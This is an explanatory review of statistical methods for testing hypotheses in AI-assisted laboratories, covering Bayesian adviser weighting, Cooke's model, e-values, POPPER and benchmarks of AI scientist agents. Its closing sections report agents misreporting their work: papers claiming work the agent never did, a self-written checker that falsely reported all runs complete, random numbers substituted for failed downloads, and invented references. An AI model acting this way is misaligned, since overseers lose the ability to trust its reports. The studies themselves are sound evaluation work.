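After a negative result from B, the laboratory should be less confident in the grain-boundary explanation, but not necessarily in the model that proposed it. That explanation may have been the best guess on the available evidence, and an adviser can also back the right explanation by luck. To learn which advisers deserve trust, the laboratory has to record the probabilities each one assigns to the results of the same experiments.

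The laboratory can use these forecasts to update the advisers' weights in the same way that it updates the probabilities of hypotheses. It multiplies each adviser's weight by the probability that the adviser gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose three advisers start with equal weights and forecast whether a new batch of the ceramic will conduct better. They give a positive result probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, so they give a negative result 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The result is negative. Because the starting weights were equal, dividing the probabilities of a negative result by their sum, 1.3, gives the new weights, which are about 0.08, 0.31 and 0.62.

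That is far too large a shift after one test. When a perfectly calibrated adviser gives a probability of 0.9, the result will still be negative one time in ten, and this may have been one of those times. If the advisers made the same forecasts in ten such tests and nine of the batches conducted better, the first adviser would finish with a weight of 0.91, so a laboratory that dropped it after the first batch would have lost its best adviser.

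The formula is so harsh because it treats the advisers as rival hypotheses and assumes that one of them is exactly right about everything. In fact, all of them are wrong to some degree, and an adviser good at forecasting conductivity may be poor at forecasting whether a synthesis will work. With enough data, the formula also gives nearly all the weight to a single adviser, even if an average of several would forecast better. Equal starting weights are also a problem when two advisers are near-duplicates, because their shared view starts with double weight. The earlier calculation of the effective number of advisers suggests that near-duplicates could be common.

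### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts faced the same problem with human experts, and many of them use the classical model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991. Analysts have applied it to melting ice sheets and volcanic hazards, among other subjects. They first ask the experts seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains how the scoring works.

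For each seed question, the expert gives three numbers: a low one that the true value should fall below only 5% of the time, a middle one that it should fall below half the time, and a high one that it should exceed only 5% of the time. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If N is the number of seed questions, p the expected share in a bin and s the actual share, the analyst calculates

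T = 2N Σ s ln(s/p)

over the four bins. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least this large.

Suppose two language models answer 20 seed questions. A calibrated model should have one true answer below its range, nine in each of the two middle bins and one above. The first model has 2, 8, 8 and 2, which gives a T of 1.8 and a calibration score of about 0.62. The second is overconfident and has 4, 6, 6 and 4, which gives a T of 12.4 and a score of about 0.006. To get each model's weight, the analyst multiplies its calibration score by an information score, which is higher when the model's ranges are narrower. Models below a minimum calibration score get no weight. If both models met that minimum and their ranges were equally narrow, the first would have about 100 times the weight of the second.

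*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises early tests that compared Cooke's weights with equal ones. Those tests favoured Cooke's method because they used its own score on the same seed questions that had determined the weights. Calleo cites other critics who note that the calibration score does not always reward experts for stating what they really believe, and that the weights depend on the choice of questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) observes that equal weights at least avoid the error of estimating weights from too little data.

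Calleo adds that the answers to seed questions often share a common cause. If a laboratory asks 20 questions about one unusual batch of ceramic, a good adviser may miss many of them because of a single anomaly. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Three real studies in the social sciences had 18 to 21 seed questions each, which carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind does not solve the problem. If every pair of errors has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

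Because of leakage, a laboratory should draw its seed questions for language models from its own unpublished measurements, if possible from different materials, instruments and years. Until it has about 20 questions, weighting the models equally is safer.

### Untested assumptions

Experiment B can also give a negative result because the single crystal is cracked. The prediction that the crystal would conduct well depended on the grain-boundary hypothesis and on the auxiliary assumptions that the crystal was intact, that it had the right composition and that the instrument was working. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics can never refute one hypothesis in isolation, because any of the assumptions behind the failed prediction may be false. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument in 1951 from physics to knowledge in general.

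The argument is correct, but it does not make experiments useless. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the crystal is cracked and would conduct badly whatever the cause of the original problem. The probabilities of a positive result from B fall to 0.72, 0.16 and 0.08. After a negative result, the probability that grain boundaries are the cause drops to 0.24 instead of 0.11, and the probability of a crack rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The result counts against both the hypothesis and the assumption that the crystal is intact, in proportions that depend on how doubtful each was beforehand. The possible crack also lowers B's expected gain from 0.45 bits to 0.28. Examining the crystal under a microscope before the measurement would recover most of that loss at little expense, so a control can be worth more than a further experiment.

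The simulation has auxiliary assumptions of its own. Bisht and colleagues mention the formula for the forces between atoms, the approximation for the behaviour of electrons and the conditions at the edge of the simulated sample, any of which could make the predicted conductivity too high. They worry that an automated system whose only goal is agreement between simulation and experiment would discard a material that performed worse than predicted, even though the poor result might be the best clue to what is wrong with the simulation.

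### Noisy and failed experiments

Measurement noise, like the cracked crystal, pulls the hypotheses' predictions closer together and so moves the Bayes factors towards 1. The stated probabilities should therefore include the noise. If the instrument gives a wrong reading one time in 20, a hypothesis that makes good conductivity certain should give a positive result a probability of 0.95, not 1.

A failed experiment, such as one in which the crystal shatters in the furnace, is not a negative result. If crystals shatter equally often under all the hypotheses, a failure doesn't change the probabilities. But a laboratory may mislead readers if it decides what counts as a failure after seeing the reading. Suppose it assumes that any negative result is a mistake, repeats B once, and reports only the second result. The probability of reporting a positive is then 0.99 under the grain-boundary hypothesis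 and 0.36 under the contact hypothesis. The Bayes factor for a reported positive falls from 4.5 to 2.75, but a reader who doesn't know that negative results are repeated will still calculate 4.5.

### Explanations patched after the result

A language model can explain almost any result. If B is negative, the model that supported the grain-boundary hypothesis might suggest that the single crystal probably contained twin boundaries, internal faults that can also block ions. That may be true, but the hypothesis was revised after the result, so it should not get credit for predicting it.

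Bayes' rule limits how probable a patched hypothesis can be. Under the grain-boundary hypothesis, a negative result had a probability of 0.1, which already had to include every way the hypothesis could be true and the crystal still conduct badly, such as twin boundaries. All these versions together have a posterior probability of 0.11, so the patched version can have at most that. It is worth keeping on the list and testing separately, for instance by looking for twins in the crystal.

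This limit holds only if the 0.9 was on record beforehand. Otherwise the adviser, or the researcher, can claim afterwards that the hypothesis had never really required a good single crystal. A laboratory can prevent this by registering its predictions, which means storing them with a date, before the experiment begins. For the ceramic, the main entries might be these:

| Hypothesis | Probability of a positive B | What would count against it |
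|---|---|---|
| Grain boundaries | 0.9 | An intact single crystal conducts as badly as the ceramic |
| Electrode contacts | 0.2 | New contacts leave the conductivity unchanged |
| Wrong simulation | 0.1 | Any sample reaches the predicted conductivity |

The record should also include how the laboratory will check the crystal, which readings will count as failures and how many repeats it will run. It is worth asking each adviser to fill in the row for the hypotheses it doesn't support, because an adviser can protect its own hypothesis with a cautious prediction. If the adviser backing the grain-boundary hypothesis had predicted 0.5, a negative result from B would have lowered that hypothesis's probability much less, but a positive result would also have raised it less. A vague prediction has this drawback only if it includes a number.

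Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI scientists would have to enter every hypothesis before any simulation or automated experiment starts, much as clinical researchers must already register their trials. Some people test many analyses and publish only the one that worked, and automated systems could do this on a far larger scale. An automated system could also enter a hypothesis with a single request, so leaving one out would be deliberate. The scheme is untested, and registration can't stop a laboratory from running an experiment privately first. It also does little good if nobody compares the finished work with the record.

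### Testing in sequence with e-values

So far, the laboratory has had a probability for each result under each hypothesis. Many hypotheses are too vague to provide one. "Gene X regulates protein Y" does not specify what any particular dataset should show, but a researcher can still test it against the null hypothesis that there is no such relationship. The usual tool is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null is true. P-values work badly when a researcher checks the data repeatedly and decides each time whether to continue, because someone who keeps testing until a p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually get one even if the null is true.

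E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with one euro and bets against the null at fair odds or worse. If the null is true, the gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten euros, no matter when he stops betting. So a researcher who rejects the null when the accumulated e-value reaches 1/α will reject a true null with probability at most α.

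Bayes factors can serve as e-values when the hypotheses make exact predictions. In experiment B, the factor for the contacts against the grain boundaries is 0.2/0.9 after a positive result and 8 after a negative one. If the grain boundaries are to blame, these results occur 90% and 10% of the time, so the factor averages 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. At α = 0.1 the laboratory would need a factor of 10 to reject the grain boundaries, so one negative result would not be enough.

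POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, applies this to hypotheses in ordinary language. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built it as a multi-agent system in which one model plays all the roles. A design agent looks for a measurable consequence of the null and proposes a test. A relevance checker discards tests that do not bear on the main hypothesis. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, p, which the program converts into an e-value:

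e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The program multiplies the e-values from successive tests and stops when the product reaches 1/α or the budget runs out.

One of the paper's examples is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. Its figures fit κ = 0.5, so that e = 0.5/√p. A test of whether the relevant proteins bind to each other gave p = 1, an e-value of 0.5, which halved the total from 1 to 0.5. A test of gene activity across tissues gave p = 0.0088, an e-value of 5.3, and raised the total to 2.67. The next test failed to produce a p-value, and the final total implies that the program counted it as another 0.5. A test of rare variants of the gene then gave p = 0.00047, an e-value of 23, which brought the total to 30.78. POPPER rejected the null because this total was well above 10, the threshold for α = 0.1. The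 conversion from p-values to e-values is strict, because a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10.

### What the guarantee depends on

The error guarantee requires three assumptions. If the main null is true, the null in every individual test must also be true. Each e-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen, so the design agent sees only the names and descriptions of the data tables. The decision to stop must depend only on the results so far.

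Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, a collection that covers six fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate immune proteins. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data, which destroys any real relationship. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 and a 10% limit on false confirmations (α = 0.1), POPPER wrongly confirmed 10.3% of the shuffled hypotheses on DiscoveryBench, and 8.2% and 8.5% on the gene sets. The paper describes all three rates as below the limit, but the first exceeds it slightly, by much less than the variation between runs. POPPER confirmed 64%, 58% and 59% of the true hypotheses in the three sets, respectively. When the researchers combined the p-values by Fisher's method, a standard technique that does not allow for optional stopping, the rates of false confirmation were 17% to 31%.

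The guarantee no longer holds when the assumptions fail. Without the relevance checker, the error rate was 30% or more on both gene sets. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER wrongly confirmed 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2, presumably because the model designed irrelevant tests or produced invalid p-values. Even in the working version, the relevance checker was a little lenient. It rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, compared with 77% for human raters. In the researchers' analysis of failures, the most common cause was a misread p-value, at 36%, while invented facts accounted for less than 1%.

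Shuffled data are also an easier challenge than most false hypotheses. In real tissue, ZAP70 and interleukin-2 could rise and fall together because both are active in immune cells, even if neither affected the other. A test for correlation would then reject its own null even though the main null was true, which violates the first assumption. Shuffling removes these correlations, so the error rates on real false hypotheses could be higher. The proof also assumes that the model's training was independent of the data, which is hard to defend for public genetic databases because thousands of papers discuss them.

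Nine computational biologists did the interleukin-2 task for comparison. Their error rate and their success in detecting true hypotheses were similar to POPPER's, though nine people are too few to rule out quite a large difference. POPPER was 9.7 times faster. It is most useful as a fast filter before laboratory work. It can't replace experiment B, because it tests one hypothesis against no effect rather than against a rival explanation, so two rivals could both pass.

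### Many hypotheses at once

POPPER's limit of 10% applies to each false hypothesis separately. Suppose a panel proposes 100 hypotheses, of which ten are true, and the laboratory runs a test on each that confirms 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It will confirm about six true hypotheses and nine false ones, so most of its confirmations will be wrong. The more ideas a panel produces, the larger the share of false confirmations the laboratory should expect, unless the extra ideas are as good as the first ones.

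One solution is to raise the threshold. To keep the chance of any false confirmation among 100 hypotheses below 10%, the laboratory would have to require an e-value of 1,000 for each, and many true hypotheses would then fail. A less strict approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hypotheses among the confirmed ones, but Huang and colleagues leave that to future work.

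The laboratory can also retest the 15 survivors on fresh data. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first, about 3.6 of the six true hypotheses and 0.9 of the nine false ones will pass. Four out of five confirmed hypotheses will then be true. A second analysis of the same database would not achieve this, because whatever misled the first analysis could easily mislead the second. If the laboratory has money for a new experiment, it should therefore spend it on the retest.

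## Simulated laboratories and past records: choosing tests and revising hypotheses

The calculations for the ceramic assume that somebody picks the informative experiment and then updates their beliefs by the right amount. Many developers want language models to do both. Old laboratory records and simulated experiments make it easy to test whether models can, because the tester already knows what the laboratory did or which law the simulator follows.

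### Choosing the next experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, an agent received the records that existed at the time, but not the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and had to commit to a next step. Reilly et al. graded the answers on 406 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. Five agents, each from a different developer, attempted every task once without seeing one another's answers.

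| Agent | All criteria passed | 95% interval | Experiment-design criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% | 9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% | 3% |

The agents were much better at interpreting old experiments than at choosing new ones. They passed 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, such as what a measurement shows, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent passed any of the thirteen criteria about which experiment should come first.

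In one task, the records covered four treatments that kill cells. One of them strongly activated the NF-κB signalling pathway within 15 minutes, but nobody had tested whether this signal helped to kill the cells or merely accompanied their death. Four of the five agents designed that test and then ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues added one sentence to the task, "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. They then added a sentence for each of four more core decisions that every agent had got wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got all four right.

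Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably use it. This is plausible, but the people who wrote the hints knew the answers, whereas a laboratory facing a new decision doesn't know which evidence to point out. GPT-6 Astra also ran only once with each hint and was not rerun without it, so luck may explain some of the changes. The sentence about causes and bystanders is general enough to include in almost any request for experiments, and it is easy to try.

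Of the criteria, 224 (55%) were passed by at least one agent, compared with 41% for the best agent alone. The five answers together therefore contained more of what the laboratory wanted than any single answer did, but someone would have to recognise the good parts to use them. Several runs of GPT-6 Astra might also have passed more criteria between them than one run did. Because each agent was run only once, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from using different models.

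No agent passed the other 182 criteria. If all the criteria had been equally hard and the agents had failed independently, there would have been only about 59 that no agent passed. Some criteria are surely harder than others, which explains part of the difference, but at least one case looks like a shared blind spot. The agents had to choose between two ways of cutting DNA into fragments for sequencing. All five preferred the one with the larger typical fragment and ignored a broad shoulder in the trace that came from uncut DNA. The laboratory judged that choice wrong, so a vote among the agents would not have corrected it.

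The test has only twenty tasks, and the criteria within a task depend on one another, as the jump from 4 to 15 shows. The team also reworked any task that a model solved trivially, which pushes the scores down. The "right" answer is the laboratory's actual decision. An experiment that an agent preferred might have been just as good, but nobody ran it. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which offers to produce this kind of data for others, so the company benefits if models appear to need such data.

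### Changing course after a result

In an informal test called Numberwang, run around the end of 2024, 11 models tried to discover hidden rules about lists of whole numbers. For each rule, a model saw three lists that followed it, then proposed its own lists and was told which ones followed it. The best model found four of the ten rules, and four models found none. Even when told to look for counterexamples, models often failed to test their hypotheses properly, and some added exceptions to a failing rule instead of dropping it. The test was small, so these results are only suggestive.

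In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied similar faults in more than 25,000 runs across eight simulated domains. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B each worked alone. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, mainly required following a procedure. Others were small investigations, in which the agent had to identify the ions in a solution, a molecule from its spectra or the layout of a hidden circuit.

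Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in the agents' written records as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing, justifying, updating a belief or committing to a conclusion. It also marked which steps depended on which. In 68% of runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. The agent never updated a belief in 71% of runs, and it revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Agents rarely (7%) ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

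The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent ignored at least one result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The rate was lower in the investigations (60%) than in the procedural work (82%), where there may be no hypothesis to revise. The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's first idea. It would be more useful to know how often agents revise when a result does contradict them. Since only 29% of runs contained any update, refutation apparently prompted most of the updates. The labeller was also one of the three models under study. I find it harder to excuse that in 63% of runs in the investigations, the agent stated a hypothesis and never designed a test for it.

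The agents were also unreliable. In the ion and spectra tasks, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of four to six independent attempts. Ríos-García and colleagues tried pasting the opening steps of a successful run into the conversation. This was enough in some of the procedural tasks, but in the ion and spectra tasks the agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. The one-sentence hints in *LabBench* worked far better, perhaps because they identified the decisive evidence, which the first steps of a solution may not contain. The models in *LabBench* were also newer, which may have contributed to the difference.

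Newer models still have trouble giving up an expected answer, however. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5, biological data from which the researchers had removed the evidence for the expected answer. The agent noted in only 35% of runs that the data could not answer the question, and in 84% of those it gave the expected answer anyway. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agent followed it in 61% of runs but kept the original answer in 30%. Most of the agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. This suggests that they took the answer from memory rather than weighing the data and rejecting them, as a scientist might reasonably do with a dataset that contradicts known biology.

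An agent may have the most trouble rejecting its own hypothesis. In one of the 20 episodes in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers planted a false claim about how electrons behave in a particle detector. The agent checked the claim against data and correctly rejected it. It then chose its own measurement for telling particles apart and defended it with three claims that its own tables refuted. Bisht and colleagues cite a related result by Ding and Li (2025), in which models in simulated research could extend known findings but consistently missed anomalies that should have led them to reject a hypothesis. They blame the shortage of published failures.

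A fixed form for recording results may help agents revise their hypotheses. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that worked from a plan spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. When a protocol required it to link each hypothesis to a test, the evidence and a new degree of belief, it completed the whole cycle from hypothesis to updated belief, sometimes raising its confidence and sometimes lowering it. The protocol requires a new number after each result, but that number can still be far too high or too low. Bayes' rule gives the correct change, and a program can apply it without a language model.

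### Leaving the choice and the update to software

Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, use language models to propose hypotheses and leave most of the other work to ordinary software. In one set of tasks, the system has to find the law that governs the speed of a simulated enzyme reaction. It can set seven quantities, including several concentrations, temperature and acidity, but some of them have no effect.

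1. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the data so far and proposes many hypotheses. The program groups those with the same structure into families, and sampling continues until the mix of families settles.
2. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, reads these families and names a leading hypothesis, some alternatives and a range of conditions worth testing.
3. If confidence in the leading hypothesis is low, the program chooses the experiment on which the hypotheses' predictions disagree most. If confidence is high, it chooses an experiment that will improve the leading hypothesis's numerical values.
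4. The simulator returns a result, and the program refits the hypotheses to all the data.
5. The program then refits the best law to random resamples of the data. Confidence rises if the resamples give consistent laws and falls if they don't. A memory stores the outcome for the next round.

In this system, the hypotheses are rivals but the models are not. The two models perform different tasks, and the larger one takes the smaller one's output as input, so this is a multi-agent system with two models rather than a panel.

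An invented example shows why the third step matters. In one hypothesis, the reaction speed v levels off as the concentration C of the starting material rises, so that v = C/(1 + C). In the rival hypothesis, too much starting material slows the enzyme down, so that v = C/(1 + C + C²/20). At C = 0.5, the predictions are 0.333 and 0.331, too close for most measurements to distinguish. At C = 20, they are 0.95 and 0.49, so a program that looks for disagreement would test the high concentration.

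Unlike expected information gain, this rule needs no prior probabilities, but it can select an experiment because a far-fetched hypothesis makes an extreme prediction about it, much as Box and Hill's bound could. A large disagreement is also less useful where the measurement is noisy, and the simulator in the main tests had no noise. When Kabra and colleagues added noise, even moderate levels sharply reduced how often the system recovered gene networks exactly.

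The table shows the share of tasks in which each method recovered the correct physics law or every link in the gene network. The physics laws are altered versions of real ones, so that a model cannot just recall them.

| Method | Physics laws | Enzyme laws | Gene networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 67.6% | 35.1% | 31.1% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 24.5% | 5.3% | – |
| Bayesian experimental design | 11.1% | 31.6% | – |
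| GIES (a graph-search method) | – | – | 6.7% |
| Sampling where uncertainty is highest | – | – | 4.4% |
| Language model that can run code | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model alone | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |

The language model tested alone was also GPT-4o-mini and could also choose its experiments, so the large gap comes from the system around the model. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software around the model hardly affected success, but they compared two simple loops that pass messages between a model and its tools, whereas in LLM-AutoSciLab the model no longer does the fitting or chooses the experiments. GPT-4o-mini is small and dated, and a current model working alone would probably do better than 6.5%.

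LLM-AutoSciLab's lead over Bayesian experimental design on enzyme laws is less secure than it looks, because it comes entirely from the hard tasks, and Bayesian design seems to have been tested on only three of those. The reported percentages fit 20 successes in 57 tasks for LLM-AutoSciLab and 12 in 38 for Bayesian design. If those counts are right, LLM-AutoSciLab solved 9 of 21 hard tasks and Bayesian design solved none of its three. On easy and medium tasks together, Bayesian design did slightly better, solving 12 of 35 while LLM-AutoSciLab solved 11 of 36.

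Kabra and colleagues also removed one component at a time, using subsets of the tasks. Without the search for disagreement, performance dropped substantially on all three benchmarks. On the physics laws, the variety of hypotheses and the check on resampled data also mattered, and without them the model reverted to textbook laws. Memory mattered most for the enzymes. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with one of three sizes of Qwen3 gave 54% to 61% on the physics laws, so the method does not depend on one developer's model.

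According to the paper's abstract, the system is two to five times as efficient as the strongest competitors, measured by how many experiments each needs to reach the same result. The detailed figures are less consistent. In one analysis of gene networks, GIES matches the system with only 1.3 times as many experiments, while in another, the runner-up on the same benchmark still trails the system after running five times as many.

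### Keeping a probability for every mechanism

The Model Discovery Agent, which Murphy tested on the same enzyme tasks among others, keeps a probability for each candidate mechanism. It calculates this by averaging how well the mechanism predicts the data over all plausible values of its adjustable parameters, which penalises flexible mechanisms. Suppose a measurement can take ten values, and a rigid mechanism gave the observed one a probability of 0.5. A flexible mechanism could be tuned to fit any of the ten, but before tuning it gave each a probability of only 0.1. The Bayes factor is then 5 in favour of the rigid mechanism, even if the flexible one fits perfectly after tuning.

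The program then chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain, which it approximates by measuring disagreement among the candidates. An experiment can be an intervention, in which the agent sets the starting conditions, varies the inputs over time or alters one of the system's properties, then observes the response. Interventions matter because two mechanisms often explain undisturbed behaviour equally well. The agent had only a few experiments to work with. In a simulation of blood glucose, it received two and chose four more, and with a simulated nerve cell it received two and chose eight more.

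The system's only language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, can suggest new mechanisms and variations on old ones. After each round of suggestions, the program recalculates the probabilities and keeps only the top candidates. Murphy acknowledges that this can discard a mechanism that would have become useful later. A laboratory doing the same by hand could keep the discarded hypotheses in a file and score them again after each surprising result.

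Murphy shows three enzyme laws that this system and LLM-AutoSciLab each inferred from 15 experiments. A prediction error under 0.05 counts as a pass.

| True law | Model Discovery Agent | LLM-AutoSciLab |
|---|---|---|
| Simple saturation | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Saturation with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | 0.033 | 0.750 |
| Fractal kinetics (speed follows a power of concentration) | 0.115 | 0.018 |

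Three examples are too few to show which system is better. In the second row, the Model Discovery Agent passed with a law that contained three factors absent from the true one. Murphy scores predictions rather than the recovery of a unique mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict the same results. A passing law can therefore be enough for a laboratory that only wants to predict conductivity, but it may not explain why a ceramic conducts badly.

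### Experiments that can never decide

Sometimes two explanations remain tied because the kind of experiment a laboratory is running can't distinguish between them. In the ceramic, the total resistance R is roughly aL + c, where L is the thickness of the sample, a is the resistance that the material adds per unit of thickness, and c is the resistance of the contacts. If every sample is 2 millimetres thick, the laboratory learns only the value of 2a + c. Raising a by 1 and lowering c by 2 would give the same predicted readings, so more measurements at that thickness can't separate the material's resistance from that of the contacts. Adding a sample 4 millimetres thick gives the value of 4a + c, and the laboratory can then solve for both a and c.

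*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) automates this check without using a language model. Its program builds a sensitivity matrix, a table with a row for each measurement and a column for each unknown. Each entry is how much the predicted measurement changes when the unknown changes. With 2-millimetre samples every row is (2, 1), so the table has only one independent row for two unknowns. A 4-millimetre sample adds an independent row, (4, 1). If there are too few independent rows, the program also checks whether any experiment of the same kind could add one. It then gives one of three verdicts: keep searching for the law with the present data, run a better experiment of the same kind, or switch to a different kind.

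Language models propose the hypotheses and experiments in a "council" of five roles, one of which drafts proposals from the contributions of the other four. The paper's most striking result is that the system reached a good understanding of a simulated force in all eight runs in one condition, compared with one run in eight in the other. However, the observations could reveal the law only in the successful condition. Shetty and Braga-Neto point out that the prompt in that condition also disclosed the existence of a hidden property, and that the runs shared a memory. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether five roles do better than a lone model. The system also includes a court with a proponent, a critic and a judge for disputed hypotheses, but the court made no model calls in any of the runs.

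The check is also useful for judging benchmarks. In DiscoverPhysics, a set of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, Shetty and Braga-Neto found two worlds where the top grade for explanation requires a distinction that no permitted experiment can reveal. All 15 models that accurately predicted the motion in these worlds failed the explanation grade. In worlds where the experiments could reveal the required distinction, five of the nine models that predicted the motion accurately failed. Anyone who saw only the scores would have blamed the models for the failures in the two flawed worlds.

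### Hypotheses about Alzheimer's disease

Unlike a simulator, real data contain no known law to check an answer against, so a system that works with them must assess its findings in other ways. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, *DeepQuest*, on brain scans, cognitive measurements and other records from the OASIS-3 cohort. It extracts open questions about Alzheimer's disease from review articles, writes hypotheses that make different predictions, and drops those that the available data cannot test. A model then ranks the rest in groups of five, using an extension of the Elo rule. A coding agent analyses the data in up to three rounds, and an audit agent checks the code and whether the results support the conclusions. The system cannot change the core hypothesis between rounds, which rules out one way of fitting a hypothesis to the results after the fact.

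DeepQuest produced 42 testable hypotheses. Three model reviewers each compared them with hypotheses from five other generative models, including GPT and Claude models, on five qualities. DeepQuest came out ahead in 14 of the 15 comparisons, though this is again only a ranking by model judges.

The main result is a "scientific finding rate" of 95.24%, or 40 of the 42 hypotheses. The system compares each conclusion with a fixed collection of earlier findings and counts it if the evidence seems sufficient and the conclusion either adds something to the collection or has no direct precedent there. A well-supported finding of no effect also counts, so the rate does not mean that 40 hypotheses turned out to be right. Jiang and colleagues state that a finding without precedent in their collection may not be new to science. The high rate may also mean that the audit is lenient, since a strict one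 would probably class more than two of the 42 results as uncertain or already known.

The stronger evidence comes from two other patient cohorts, ADNI and AIBL. Jiang and colleagues checked three selected findings there, including a link between neuropsychiatric symptoms and dementia risk, and the key associations mostly appeared in these cohorts too. Checking new cohorts can expose patterns peculiar to the first dataset, but it can't establish that the symptoms cause dementia. Early brain damage might cause both, and an observational study would find the same association either way.

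### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, collected 15 unpublished research ideas from ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories. The ideas followed up on the scientists' own papers in quantum computing, plasma physics, materials science and related fields, and all posed problems that could be solved by computation. Each scientist also stated what a successful paper would have to establish. Nine models, each working alone in its own agent software, received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of requirements. They had no time limit and could resume unfinished work up to five times.

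None of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements, and 114 failed the integrity check. The 21 that passed it came from GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15 papers), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). In 90 of the failed papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded numbers as computed results. A paper failed if it broke a single integrity rule, but 104 would still have failed if meeting 90% of the rules had been enough to pass.

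GPT-6 Astra also graded each paper four times, with a majority deciding each item. It was therefore judging its own work, and the contestant with the second-most passes came from the same developer. Experiments on self-preference give reason for some doubt about GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes. Favouritism can't explain why no paper met the scientists' full standard, since GPT-6 Astra failed its own papers on that too.

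Lee and colleagues compared the grading with criticisms that the original scientists wrote without knowing which model had written each paper. When the grading addressed a major weakness that a scientist had raised, it agreed with the scientist 83% of the time. The papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison could not show whether GPT-6 Astra was lenient towards its own work. It also started from the scientists' criticisms, so it measured how often the judge caught a real fault, not how often it alleged a false one. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) similarly complains that the field's evidence of unreliable reports comes almost entirely from expert review or a single model judge, and that nobody has compared the verdicts with blinded human labels claim by claim. So 114 is one model's estimate, and the true number could be lower or higher.

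People read the detailed records of 64 attempts, and their findings support the general picture. In 58 attempts the agent was too easily satisfied with its own work, and in 34 it noticed a shortfall and wrote up the paper anyway. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch program included only one setting. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from that program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though the agent had never launched four of the planned runs. A checker based on the original plan would have caught the mistake, but every later review relied on this one.

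### Checking a result before it counts

If an adviser both proposes a hypothesis and reports the result of its test, the report is much weaker evidence than a measurement. In the single-crystal experiment, a positive result favours the grain boundaries over the contacts by a Bayes factor of 4.5 (0.9/0.2). Suppose that 30% of an agent's reports are positive regardless of how the crystal behaved, because the agent made up the reading or ran the wrong analysis. A reported positive then has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 if the grain boundaries are the main cause and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 if the contacts are, so the Bayes factor drops to 2.1. More runs by the same agent would not fix this if each run repeated the same error.

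Faulty reports can look normal. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes earth-science agents that responded to a failed download by filling variables named as if they held model output with random numbers. In one literature review, 7 of 21 references had never appeared in anything the agent had retrieved. Another agent gave the distance from an inland city to the coast as about 392 kilometres. The figure was roughly right, but it came from the model's memory, and a reader could not distinguish it from the numbers that came from data. The developers now use ordinary software to block the random-number pattern and check every reference against the sources the agent retrieved.

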